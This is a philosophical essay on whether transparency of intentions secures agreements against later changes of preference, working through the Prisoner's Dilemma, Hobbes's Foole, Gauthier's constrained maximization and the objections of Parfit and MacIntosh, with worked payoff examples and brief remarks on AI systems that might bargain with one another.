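# Transparency and commitment among agents: does observing another's reasoning secure an agreement against later changes of preference?

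## Why can an agreement fail when nothing is hidden?

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from an agreement, but one of them will have reason to break it when the time comes to carry it out. A buyer who pays before the goods arrive faces this problem, and so does a state that disarms before its rival. Philosophers and economists have long studied the problem, and artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up more recently because AI systems may come to bargain with one another.

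One proposed remedy is transparency, which means that others can observe an agent's preferences, dispositions, reasoning or code without error. (An agent is anything that makes choices, whether a person, a firm, a state or a computer program.) We distrust promises largely because we can't see the intentions of whoever makes them, so letting each side read the other's intentions, or inspect the program that will make its decisions, might seem to prevent betrayal. How far transparency helps depends on what others can see and when.

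### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of this difficulty is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players separately make a single choice to cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried a game of this form on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing while the other stays silent.

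The same entry has a gentler example that is closer to the subject of agreements. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each would prefer the other's. Both would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Let two caps be worth 5, the preferred cap 3, the original cap 1, and no cap 0. In each cell below, Rose's payoff comes first.

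| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Rose defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 3 by handing over hers and 5 by keeping it. If Bill keeps his cap, she gets 0 by handing over hers and 1 by keeping it. Rose therefore does better by keeping her cap whatever Bill does. Game theorists say that defection (keeping the cap) strictly dominates cooperation (handing it over). Bill is in the same position, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by swapping.

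Rose needs to know only her own payoffs, so the argument holds even when nothing is hidden. If she could look into Bill's mind and see whether he was about to hand over his cap or keep it, she would do better to keep hers in either case. Observation could change the result only if one player's move depended on what that player saw in the other, so that Rose would not get Bill's cap if she kept her own. Computer programs that read each other's code can depend on each other in this way.

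The problem doesn't require selfishness either, since the payoffs stand for whatever the agent cares about. In *Practical Reason and Preference*, their introduction to a volume of essays on the philosopher David Gauthier, Morris and Ripstein describe parents who buy larger and larger cars to protect their children from other parents' large cars. All the parents would be better off if they could commit to small cars.

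Morris and Ripstein point out that agreeing beforehand to swap would not solve Bill and Rose's problem, since the choice between keeping the agreement and breaking it has the same incentives as the original choice. An outside power could punish whoever breaks it, and societies rely on such powers all the time. But enforcement uses up resources to get people to do something that already serves their interests.

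### When one side moves first

In most agreements, one side acts before the other. In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined two neighbouring farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and another whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each could use the other's labour, but neither feels any kindness for the other or trusts him to return a day's work, so they work alone and both lose their harvests. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf, 2009) treats this as a commitment problem and draws it as a tree of successive choices.

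With the payoffs from the caps, the farmers' situation becomes a sequential exchange, in which one agent may help first and the other then chooses whether to return the help. It can end in three ways:

- The first agent gives no help, and both get 1.
- The first agent helps and the second returns the help, and both get 3.
- The first agent helps and the second keeps the benefit without returning it. The second agent gets 5 and the first gets 0.

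By the time the second agent chooses, it already has the help, so it is choosing between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 5. If it takes the higher payoff, it keeps the benefit and the first agent gets 0. The first agent can predict this and would get 1 by declining to help, so it declines. Both agents then get 1 when both could have had 3, so the second agent is also worse off because it would have taken the 5.

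The first agent can have reason to decline to help even if it isn't certain that it will be cheated. If it puts the probability of a return at *p*, helping is worth 3*p* on average and declining is worth 1, so it should help only when *p* is above one third. What it observes about the second agent affects this decision by raising or lowering *p*.

All this assumes a single exchange. Hume thought that farmers have good reason to return help when they expect to deal again with each other, and with neighbours who hear how they behaved. Vanderschraaf makes the more general point that ordinary exchanges are part of a long sequence, so someone who cheats today risks losing future partners. That motive may hold most everyday agreements together. Considering a single exchange excludes it, which lets us ask what transparency could do without it.

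### Hobbes's Foole

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a government to compel people, "he that performeth first has no assurance the other will perform after", because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. He then gave the opposing case to a character he called the Foole. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking them is called injustice, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. He asks why, if it is reasonable for everyone to pursue their own good, anyone should perform after the other party has already done so, when performing no longer benefits them.

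Hobbes answered that it is unreasonable to do something that will foreseeably ruin you, even if luck saves you. He argued that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join an alliance only through their mistake. He can't sensibly stake his life on their making that mistake.

The answer depends on other people finding out about broken agreements. Vanderschraaf considers it inconclusive because it relies on assumptions about what everyone knows about everyone else, which may not hold in actual societies. He sharpens the difficulty with an "Invisible Foole", who can break agreements without harming his reputation. This example may suggest that concealment is the only problem, and that a Foole whom everyone could see through would have to keep his agreements.

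An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that transparency does not always secure an agreement. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a large reward for a lift home, but he can pay it only once they get there. The man is transparent, in that a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying, so he knows that he would break his promise. The stranger can see that he knows this and drives off, leaving him in the desert for the night.

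Parfit argues that the man can't decide to pay, even though that decision would get him home. The man knows that he never does what is worse for him, and he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. If he could sincerely decide to pay, he would not be the kind of person the example describes. He would have been better off if he were trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him.

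The stranger could see that the promise was worthless, whereas a skilled liar might have got his lift. An agreement can therefore fail when nothing is hidden, because one party can see the other's reason to break it. Gauthier's own answer to the Foole starts from this point. He holds that agents whose intentions others can at least partly see do better to become the kind that keeps fair agreements.

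### What there is to observe

"Nothing is hidden" can mean different things. Parfit's stranger could tell whether the man was lying. Another observer might know what an agent wants but not how it decides, or might have its whole program but be unable to understand it.

An agent's preferences are its ranking of outcomes by how much it wants them. Seeing them in the sequential exchange is discouraging, because the second agent ranks 5 above 3. A disposition is a standing tendency to choose a certain way in a certain kind of situation, and it can conflict with a preference. An agent might find the 5 more attractive and still be disposed to return help. But seeing this disposition does not show for certain what the agent will do. Hobbes remarked that a righteous man remains righteous after a few unjust actions that come from sudden passion or mistake, and one such action may be enough to make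 the agreement fail for the other party.

Agents reason from their wants and beliefs to a choice, and an intention is the state of that reasoning once they have made up their minds. We often predict one another correctly, which suggests that people are at least translucent, meaning that others detect their real intentions more often than chance, though not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act. The same entry also questions why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention, even a visible one, if there is some benefit in ignoring it.

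An agent can have a complete copy of another agent's code, the program that produces its choices, without understanding how it works. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis of how AI systems might make binding promises to each other, Leskelä compares this problem to reading a brain. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but, after years of work, still can't explain most of how the worm functions. AI systems trained in complex environments may be similarly hard to understand, even for other AI systems.

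That leaves past conduct, which an observer can judge without looking inside the agent, and which Hobbes and Hume relied on as evidence. But as Leskelä points out, if the stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they would do when the stakes are high. A clean record in small matters is then rather weak evidence of how an agent will act in large ones.

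### Inspection, agreement and performance

Even complete observation happens at a particular time. An agreement between agents that can examine each other involves three times: inspection, when one agent observes the other; agreement, when they settle what each will do; and performance, when the agent that has already received its benefit either does its part or doesn't. In Parfit's desert example, inspection and agreement both happen at the roadside, and performance would happen after the drive, at the man's house. The interval could just as easily be a season or ten years.

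On the usual theory of rational choice, as Morris and Ripstein set it out, an agent chooses the available action that best serves its ends given its beliefs. So a rational agent may act differently when it is time to carry out the agreement than it would have when its reasoning was inspected, because its opportunities, beliefs, or preferences have changed.

Opportunities are the actions open to an agent and the results those actions would have. If one of Hume's farmers receives his neighbour's help and breaks a leg that night, he can't work the next day, whatever he wants. Hobbes held that if performance turns out to be impossible, the promiser still owes its value or, failing that, an honest effort to do as much as he can. The stranded driver's temptation is also a matter of opportunity, though less obviously. He wants the same things at his front door as he did at the roadside, but now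 he has had his ride and no longer needs the stranger's trust, so he can keep his money too. Anyone who knew his preferences could have predicted this temptation.

Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true. Suppose the farmer's leg is fine, but he hears that hail has flattened his neighbour's corn, and he stays at home because he thinks there is nothing left to harvest. In one sense he no longer wants to go, but what he ultimately wants hasn't changed, and he would pick up his tools if the report turned out to be false. Hobbes allowed new information to undo an agreement, but he thought a worry that didn't stop someone from promising was no excuse for failing to perform. A party's fear of being cheated therefore makes a covenant void only if it comes from something that arose after they made it, such as "some new fact or other sign of the will not to perform".

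Preference change, finally, is a change in what the agent ultimately wants. Suppose the second agent in the sequential exchange cares about keeping its word, so that breaking it would feel like a loss of 3. Keeping the benefit without returning the help is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to it, which is less than the 3 it gets by returning the help. The first agent inspects it, correctly finds that it intends to return the help, and goes ahead. Before the second agent performs, it comes to care less about its word, and breaking it would now feel like a loss of only 1. Keeping the benefit is now worth 5 − 1 = 4, which is more than 3, so it doesn't return the help. The agreement fails even though nobody lied, the inspection was accurate at the time, and the options and facts did not change.

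Such changes are common in people. Parfit mentions that changing one's work, moving house, reading certain books or having children may alter one's motives, sometimes predictably. An agent may also reason its way into new preferences, by concluding that it was wrong to care so much about something, or something outside the agent may change them, as when a developer retrains an AI system. An inspector could at least look for reasoning that is heading towards a change, but a developer's plan to retrain the system may not be anywhere in the agent.

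An observer can't tell from a broken agreement which of these things has happened, or whether any has. Morris and Ripstein credit Gauthier with separating an agent who acts contrary to reason from one whose rationality is intact but whose preferences have changed. A farmer waiting alone in his field can't tell which kind of agent let him down, and he loses the same corn either way. But the difference matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to help first, because an inspection that could rule out weakness of will might still miss a change of preference. The question about transparency and commitment is therefore whether what an observer sees of an agent at the time of inspection settles what that agent does at the time of performance.

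## Does it pay to be trustworthy when others can see your intentions?

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that it does, even for people who care only about their own good. His answer to the Foole compares how trustworthy and untrustworthy agents would fare among people who can tell them apart, without relying on conscience or punishment.

A straightforward maximizer does whatever is best for it at the moment. A constrained maximizer is disposed to keep fair agreements with those it believes share this disposition, even when breaking them would benefit it more. But it does its part only if, given what it thinks the others will do, it expects to do better than it would if everyone looked after themselves.

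In the cap game, suppose Rose thinks there is a one-half chance that Bill will hand over his cap. Handing over hers is then worth 1.5 on average, more than the 1 she would get if they both kept their caps. A constrained Rose therefore hands it over, even though keeping it would be worth 3 on average (half the time 5, half the time 1). If she thought Bill's chance of cooperating was below one third, she would keep her cap.

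### When everyone can see everyone's disposition

Suppose Rose can choose what kind of agent to be before she meets Bill. The dominance argument seems to favour being a straightforward maximizer. If Bill is going to hand over his cap, she would get 5 as a maximizer instead of 3, and if he is going to keep it, she would keep hers and get 1 whichever kind she is.

Gauthier rejected this argument because it assumes Bill would act the same way whatever Rose's disposition. If Bill is a constrained maximizer and can see Rose's disposition, he will hand over his cap only if she is constrained too. A straightforward Rose therefore gets 1 rather than 5, while a constrained Rose gets 3. If Bill is a straightforward maximizer, Rose gets 1 either way.

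Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers among the people Rose might meet. If dispositions are fully visible, Rose averages 1 + 2*r* as a constrained maximizer and 1 as a straightforward maximizer. Even if only a tenth of the population is constrained, she averages 1.2 by being constrained, compared with 1 by being straightforward.

Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, distinguishes people who do badly because they misjudge which act is best from people who do badly even though every act they perform is the best one open to them. Gauthier's straightforward maximizers can belong to the second group, because they lose better options as a result of their disposition.

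All this assumes that constrained maximizers can exclude a straightforward maximizer. Between two people that is easy, because Bill loses nothing by refusing to swap with someone who would cheat him. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel 1987) gives a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma in which excluding someone leaves the others worse off. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, Level is a straightforward maximizer, and all three are transparent. If all three defect, Row and Column get 2 each. If Row and Column cooperate while Level defects, they get 3 each, so they cooperate even though they can see that Level will contribute nothing.

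Level benefits from Row and Column's cooperation, which continues even though he defects. If he were constrained, he would cooperate too and do worse, since defecting always gives an individual a higher payoff in this game. But if Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would be the only cooperator left and would get 1 by cooperating, so Column would defect as well and Row would get 2 instead of 3. Row therefore benefits from being constrained, because Column's cooperation depends on his.

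Sobel's example is a counterexample to Gauthier's claim that cooperation which fails to exclude straightforward maximizers will be ineffective and leave no benefits to share. Row and Column could adopt the harsher policy of refusing to cooperate unless Level does, but each would lose a point whenever Level kept his disposition. The policy would help them only if Level could still change his disposition in response. I think the objection succeeds against the claim that constraint is best for every transparent agent. It does not affect two-person cases such as the sequential exchange.

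### When others can see only part of the truth

People are at best translucent, so Gauthier also considered agents who sometimes misread each other. His model allows three kinds of meeting:

- Two constrained maximizers recognise each other with probability *p*. They then cooperate and get 3 each.
- A straightforward maximizer passes for a constrained one with probability *q*. It then gets 5 and its victim gets 0.
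- In all other meetings there is no cooperation, and both get 1.

A constrained maximizer starts from 1. It gains 2 whenever it meets and recognises another of its kind, which happens with probability *rp*, and it loses 1 whenever a straightforward maximizer fools it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1 and gains 4 whenever it fools a constrained one, which happens with probability *rq*. The averages are:

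- Constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*

Constraint pays when 2*rp* is greater than 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

The 2 appears because fooling someone gains twice as much as cooperating with them. The remaining term comes from the losses of those who are fooled. It grows as constrained maximizers become scarcer, because each one then meets more cheats and fewer partners.

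Gauthier's own formula is more general. He scaled the payoffs so that successful cheating is worth 1 and being cheated is worth 0. If mutual cooperation is worth *c* and no cooperation is worth *d*, constraint pays when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d*/[*r*(*c* − *d*)].

Dividing the cap payoffs by 5 gives *c* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.2, and the formula reduces to the one above. Gauthier's illustration used *c* = 2/3 and *d* = 1/3, which gives the somewhat stricter condition *p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*. He imagined a population split evenly between constrained and straightforward maximizers. Constrained maximizers cooperate successfully in two thirds of their meetings with each other and avoid exploitation in four fifths of their meetings with straightforward maximizers, so *p*/*q* is 3.33, just above the required 3.

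Suppose each constrained maximizer has the same probability of reading anyone's disposition correctly, independently of the other party's reading. Two of them recognise each other only if both read correctly, so *p* is the square of that probability, while *q* is the chance of a single misreading. The last column below gives the accuracy at which constraint becomes advantageous.

| Share constrained (*r*) | *p*/*q* needed, cap payoffs | *p*/*q* needed, Gauthier's payoffs | Accuracy needed, cap payoffs |
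|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 2.11 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 11 | 88% |

Detecting intentions slightly better than chance, which is 50%, is not enough to make constraint worthwhile. Even if almost everyone is constrained, accuracy has to be about 73%. If nobody else is constrained, a lone constrained maximizer does worse than its neighbours unless detection is perfect, because it has no one to cooperate with and can still be fooled.

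In the model, *r* is a fact about the population that the newcomer can look up. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that this suits a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, but not two rational actors who are each choosing what kind of agent to be. He concludes that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

We can see the difficulty by setting *p* to 0.8 and *q* to 0.2 and working out what Rose gets on average from each disposition, given Bill's disposition.

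| | Bill constrained | Bill straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose constrained** | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| **Rose straightforward** | 1.8 | 1 |

Rose and Bill each do better to match the other's disposition, whether constrained or straightforward. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side is willing to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Translucency has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into this more hopeful problem, but Rose still doesn't know which disposition Bill will choose. With these numbers, she does better to be constrained only if she thinks the chance that he will be is above one fifth.

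Gauthier later moved in a similar direction. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, reports that Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in 1993. He came to believe that a theory of rational cooperation must solve an assurance game, which involves intentions, plans and trust, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why not just seem trustworthy?

Parfit objected to Gauthier that if the benefit of being trustworthy comes from other people's trust, it would be best to have their trust and cheat them anyway. According to Parfit's later essay *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier replied that we are too translucent to manage such deceit. Because we would sometimes fail to conceal our intentions while negotiating, he argued, we do better on balance to be really trustworthy.

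This is a claim about how hard it is to lie, and it could be true of only some agents. In the model, a better liar has a higher *q*. In an evenly divided population, again with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.7 and straightforward maximizers 1.4, so constraint is the better policy. But if one straightforward maximizer practises until its own chance of passing for constrained rises to 0.4, its average rises to 1.8. If practising lowers its payoff by less than 0.1 per meeting, it still does better than the constrained maximizers, and Gauthier's argument gives it no reason to reform.

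The honest agents can respond by looking more carefully, but they gain less from looking than the liars gain from hiding. In this population, the extra concealment is worth 0.4 per meeting to a liar. If all the straightforward maximizers learn to conceal their intentions this well, a constrained maximizer who makes the effort to bring *q* back down to 0.2 gains only 0.1, ignoring any improvement in recognising honest partners, because half of its meetings are with honest agents. The gap widens as the constrained share of the population grows. When that share reaches nine tenths, the same concealment is worth 0.72 to a liar, while the same vigilance is worth 0.02 to an honest agent. Members of a mostly trustworthy community therefore have little individual reason to keep checking.

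Trusting everyone less is easier than getting better at spotting liars, but it also turns away honest partners. If constrained maximizers respond to a rise in *q* by trusting half as many people of every kind, *p* and *q* both fall by half and their ratio stays the same. Greater suspicion restores the advantage of constraint only if it turns away a larger share of liars than of honest partners.

So Gauthier's reply works where intentions are hard to hide and others can easily detect them. That may be true among people who have known each other for years. The reply is much less convincing when applied to a stranger who is good at deceiving people, or to anyone who can prepare for having their intentions examined.

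There is also some evidence that people exaggerate their own translucency. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how detectable their lies were. Someone who makes that mistake may stay honest out of caution, but learning the truth would weaken that caution.

### Plans that leak

Gauthier asked agents to change how they choose, whereas *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) keeps ordinary utility maximizers and changes what they believe about being observed.

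In the opening example, two large firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, so this is another Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. A firm planning to cooperate would gain the reward by switching to suing, but it believes the other firm would sue too if the new plan leaked. It sticks to cooperation if the chance of a leak multiplied by the penalty is greater than the reward. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, any chance of a leak above 5% is enough.

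Standard game theory excludes this reasoning because it holds everyone else's actions fixed when calculating whether a player would gain by switching to another action. Halpern and Pass instead let a player believe that if she switched, the others would switch too. They considered modeling each leak as a separate move in the game, but players could then respond to leaks, and those responses could leak too, without end. It would also be unclear what it means to intend an action if a player could revise the intention at any point.

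Letting players hold such beliefs makes it much harder to call an action irrational. Halpern and Pass show that an action is irrational under every possible belief only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative. They call such an action minimax dominated. Handing over her cap could bring Rose 3, and keeping it could bring her as little as 1, so handing it over isn't minimax dominated. Keeping the cap isn't either, since it could bring her 5 and handing it over could bring her 0. Translucency therefore makes cooperation a reasonable choice for someone with the right beliefs, but not the only reasonable choice.

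Capraro and Halpern work out which beliefs make cooperation rational. They describe a player who intends to cooperate and believes that the other player will detect a change of plan with probability *α* and respond by defecting. Otherwise, the player expects the other to cooperate with probability *β*. If cooperating costs the player *c* and gives the other a benefit *b*, the player expects *βb* − *c* from cooperating and (1 − *α*)*βb* from defecting. Cooperation is therefore rational when *αβb* > *c*. This fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more in Prisoner's Dilemmas when the benefit is larger and the cost is smaller.

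The same reasoning applies to the cap payoffs, although their form is slightly different. Rose expects 3*β* if she hands over her cap and 1 + 4(1 − *α*)*β* if she decides to keep it. Handing it over is better when *α* is greater than (1 + *β*)/(4*β*). If she is certain that Bill means to cooperate, the chance that he will notice a change of plan must be above one half. If she thinks he is as likely to defect as to cooperate, that chance must be above three quarters. Once she puts the chance that he means to cooperate as low as one third, no chance of detection is high enough, and a constrained Rose would stop cooperating at the same point.

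Both theories therefore need a good chance of detection and enough confidence in the other side. Gauthier's agents detect a standing disposition, and his condition depends on how common that disposition is and how often others can fake it. In Halpern and Pass's theory, by contrast, a particular plan to defect may leak, and a translucent player cooperates because she fears the response. Her beliefs about detection are enough to make her cooperate, even if they are false. Capraro and Halpern use the theory to explain cooperation between anonymous strangers playing over computers, who cannot see each other's guilt. They suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life into the laboratory, where they are arguably inappropriate.

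Fear of a response also depends on the other side still being able to respond. In the sequential exchange, the first agent can't take its help back, so a leak after it has helped gives the second agent, if it is an ordinary maximizer, no reason to return the help. To matter, a leak would have to come while the first agent was still deciding whether to help, and it could then reveal only what the second agent planned at that time.

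### When the disposition pays

A constrained maximizer would return the help even though no response is possible, which is why Gauthier thought agents need a disposition and not just a fear of discovery. But the benefit he cites for the disposition comes from being admitted to agreements. Parfit argues that Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness is in our interests "when we are negotiating our agreements".

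If one of Hume's farmers is arranging next year's help while he pays back this year's, his neighbour is still judging him, so he still gains by being trustworthy. But Parfit points out that we could break some promises secretly and swiftly, with no new negotiation under way. In those cases it would be better for us to lose the disposition to be trustworthy, if only for long enough to break the promise. Parfit and the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh have pressed Gauthier on whether an agent should keep the disposition at that stage. The argument from translucency gives the second agent in the sequential exchange a reason to be trustworthy until the first agent has helped.

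## Is it rational to keep an agreement once the other side has acted?

The first agent has now helped, and the second has a benefit it can't lose. The second agent gets 3 if it returns the help and 5 if it doesn't. Nobody else will hear what it does, and the two will never deal again. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, calls this the compliance problem and distinguishes it from the bargaining problem of settling what each side should do.

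Gauthier argues in two steps that it is rational to return the help. First, it was rational for the second agent to become a constrained maximizer, because such agents receive help when others can see what they are like. Second, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt, even when another act would benefit the agent more. Parfit and MacIntosh grant the first step, at least for transparent agents, but reject the second.

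### A disposition that has done its work

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) applies Gauthier's reasoning again after the second agent has been helped. Beforehand, a visible disposition to return help was worth 3 to that agent, and a visible disposition to cheat was worth 1. Afterwards, a disposition to return the help is worth 3, and one to keep the benefit without returning it is worth 5. If it is rational to adopt whichever disposition is worth most, the second agent should now become a straightforward maximizer. Keeping the benefit is then rational by Gauthier's own standard, because it comes from a disposition that it was rational to adopt.

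The second agent need not have learned anything new in the meantime. As MacIntosh (1991) points out in *Preference's Progress*, both agents knew from the start what each disposition could lead to. But the disposition to keep the agreement can no longer bring the second agent help, and can only lower that agent's payoff by 2.

An observer can work this out too. If the first agent correctly sees that the second is a constrained maximizer, and also that it is rational and free to change, it should expect the second to have dropped the disposition by the time it has to perform. MacIntosh concludes that nobody has reason to cooperate with such an agent merely because it has the disposition, so adopting it would be pointless. Both agents are back to receiving 1 each, even though the first read the second correctly. To predict whether the second will perform, the first needs to know whether it can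 drop the disposition as well as whether it has it.

Gauthier could reply that the best disposition is the one with the best results overall, and that a disposition the agent would later drop wouldn't secure the other agent's help. MacIntosh accepts that this is a good reason to want a permanent disposition before the first agent decides. But it isn't a reason to keep that disposition afterwards, when a disposition to cheat is best.

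Mark Vorobej made a similar objection to Gauthier's views on nuclear deterrence. A state may prevent an attack by really intending to retaliate, although retaliation would only add to the harm. Vorobej argued that once an attack has come, the best disposition is not to retaliate. Gauthier thought that reconsidering at that stage counts the same risk twice, because the state already allowed for having to retaliate when it chose its policy. MacIntosh (1991) answers in *Retaliation Rationalized* that the state's situation has changed, because the policy can no longer deter the enemy and can only cause harm.

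This answer applies less well to the exchange, because the second agent took no gamble. It expected from the start to receive help and then give up 2. But the help no longer depends on the agent's disposition, which is enough for MacIntosh's objection to apply.

### Mechanism or preference?

If the second agent could not drop its disposition, the first agent could rely on it. MacIntosh finds two accounts of such a permanent disposition in Gauthier's writings, and neither lets Gauthier describe cooperation as both rational and constrained.

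The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by hypnosis or a very strong habit, that makes the agent return the help whatever the agent wants at the time. The agent would rather have the 5 and would switch the mechanism off if it could. It had a good reason to acquire the mechanism, but MacIntosh argues that this reason doesn't make the resulting act rational. To acquire such a mechanism is to have "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally", and it is doubtful whether the agent's cooperation is voluntary.

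The disposition might instead be a new preference. The second agent has come to care more about cooperating with others who also care about cooperating than about the extra 2. It now returns the help because it most wants to, so the act is rational and voluntary in the ordinary sense. But the agent isn't holding itself back from anything, so it is no longer a *constrained* maximizer.

Peter Danielson, another philosopher working on these problems, asked MacIntosh whether the two answers differ, since preferences also cause behaviour whether or not there was a good reason for having them. MacIntosh replied that what matters is how the disposition fits with everything else the agent wants. If an urge to return help conflicts with the agent's wants taken together, he argued, acting on it is irrational whether we call it a mechanism or a preference.

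The first agent may not care about any of this, since it gets 3 either way. The dilemma is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants the agreement kept, provided they can distinguish a mechanism the agent can switch off from one it can't.

### When does the disposition have to pay?

Gauthier might try to block MacIntosh's objection by specifying when a disposition has to be good for the agent. Parfit considers three versions of the principle, which he calls A, B and C.

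On one view, it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. Parfit tests this view with two people on a desert island who are transparent to each other. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other can keep his freedom only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On this view, it is rational to refuse the coconut and die. When Parfit first raised such cases, Gauthier accepted the conclusion and wrote, "We are unmoved".

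Gauthier later moved to B, which requires that we *still* have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better. The islander is about to die because of his disposition, so under B he no longer has to act on it. But suppose that without it he would have obeyed a fatal order years ago. His disposition has then done him more good than harm over his whole life, and B again implies that he should refuse and die. Parfit finds some appeal in standing by a disposition that has served us well when this means keeping promises, but little when it means ignoring threats.

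In the last version of the story, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and the islander will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. He would clearly be rational to lose his disposition if he could. Parfit sees no reason why acting on a disposition should be rational when keeping it would be irrational.

That leads to C, which says that acting on a disposition is rational only if having it is making our lives go better now. The table shows how all three principles apply to the islander, whose disposition once saved his life, and to the second agent.

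| Principle | When the disposition has to benefit the agent | Islander after the rescuers land | Second agent after receiving help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | When acquired, on the evidence at the time | Refuses and dies | Returns the help |
| B | Over the agent's life as a whole | Refuses and dies | Returns the help |
| C | At the time of acting | Gives up the coconut | Keeps the benefit |

With A, Gauthier can keep his argument for promises, but he has to ignore evidence that a disposition was a mistake. B allows him to consider that evidence, but it also allows past benefits to justify a disastrous act. C avoids both problems but no longer supports keeping the promise, because trustworthiness stops benefiting the second agent once the first has helped.

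Gauthier might answer that a truly trustworthy person couldn't break the promise, so it makes no sense to call keeping it irrational. Parfit returns to the island example to argue that if the islander tries to hand over the coconut but can't bring himself to, his refusal is still irrational.

Another of Parfit's examples separates the value of a disposition from the value of the acts it causes. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but while insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's principle implies that even this is rational, since the act comes from a useful state of mind. Parfit finds that very hard to believe. The man's visible insanity protects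 his children, and burning the manuscripts is only an unwelcome side effect.

Returning help is far less strange than burning manuscripts, but Parfit's distinction applies to it too. The second agent received help because it was visibly disposed to return it, and it gained nothing by actually returning the help later.

### Gauthier's later test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) moved from dispositions to ways of deliberating. As MacIntosh (2022) summarises the theory, rational choice aims to make one's life go as well as possible, and the correct way to deliberate is whichever way achieves this. A rational person need not pick the best available act every time. But carrying out an intention is irrational if she expects it to leave her worse off than if she had never formed the intention, and in that case forming it is irrational too.

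The second agent passes this test because returning the help leaves it with 3, and it would have had 1 if it had never intended to return it. The 5 is not part of the comparison. A state that has failed to deter an attack would fail the test by retaliating, because that would leave it worse off than if it had never formed the intention. Unlike A, the test therefore treats an assurance differently from a threat.

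It is less clear why the second agent should compare 3 with 1. By the time it performs, it has already agreed, so it can only choose between 3 and 5. Gauthier can say that people who deliberate in his way get more help and so have better lives. But MacIntosh's first objection then seems to apply again, because the second agent would now do better to deliberate differently.

The test also depends on what makes the agent's life go well. Suppose we measure this by how well its desires are satisfied, and the second agent comes to hate the work so much that returning the help is worth only 0.5 to it. Performing would then leave it worse off than if it had never agreed. On Gauthier's later theory, it can be rational to keep the agreement even when breaking it would yield 5, but not after a large enough change in what the agent wants.

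### The toxin puzzle

A puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983 suggests that the second agent may be unable even to intend to keep the agreement. In MacIntosh's version (*Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, 1992), someone offers you a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you sick for a while but do no lasting harm. You get the money for intending to drink it, whether or not you do.

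You would gladly accept the sickness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that, so you will have no reason to drink it. Because you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it, however much you want the money.

If the first agent can read intentions, it is in the position of the person offering the money. It provides help if it finds that the second agent intends to return it, so the help corresponds to the million dollars and returning it corresponds to drinking the toxin. A second agent that knows it will prefer to keep the benefit can't intend to return it, much as Parfit's stranded driver couldn't decide to pay. The cases differ in that drinking the toxin benefits nobody, whereas the first agent gets 3 instead of 0 if the second performs. That gives a kind second agent a reason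 to perform, but if it cared enough about the first agent to give up 2, there would have been no commitment problem.

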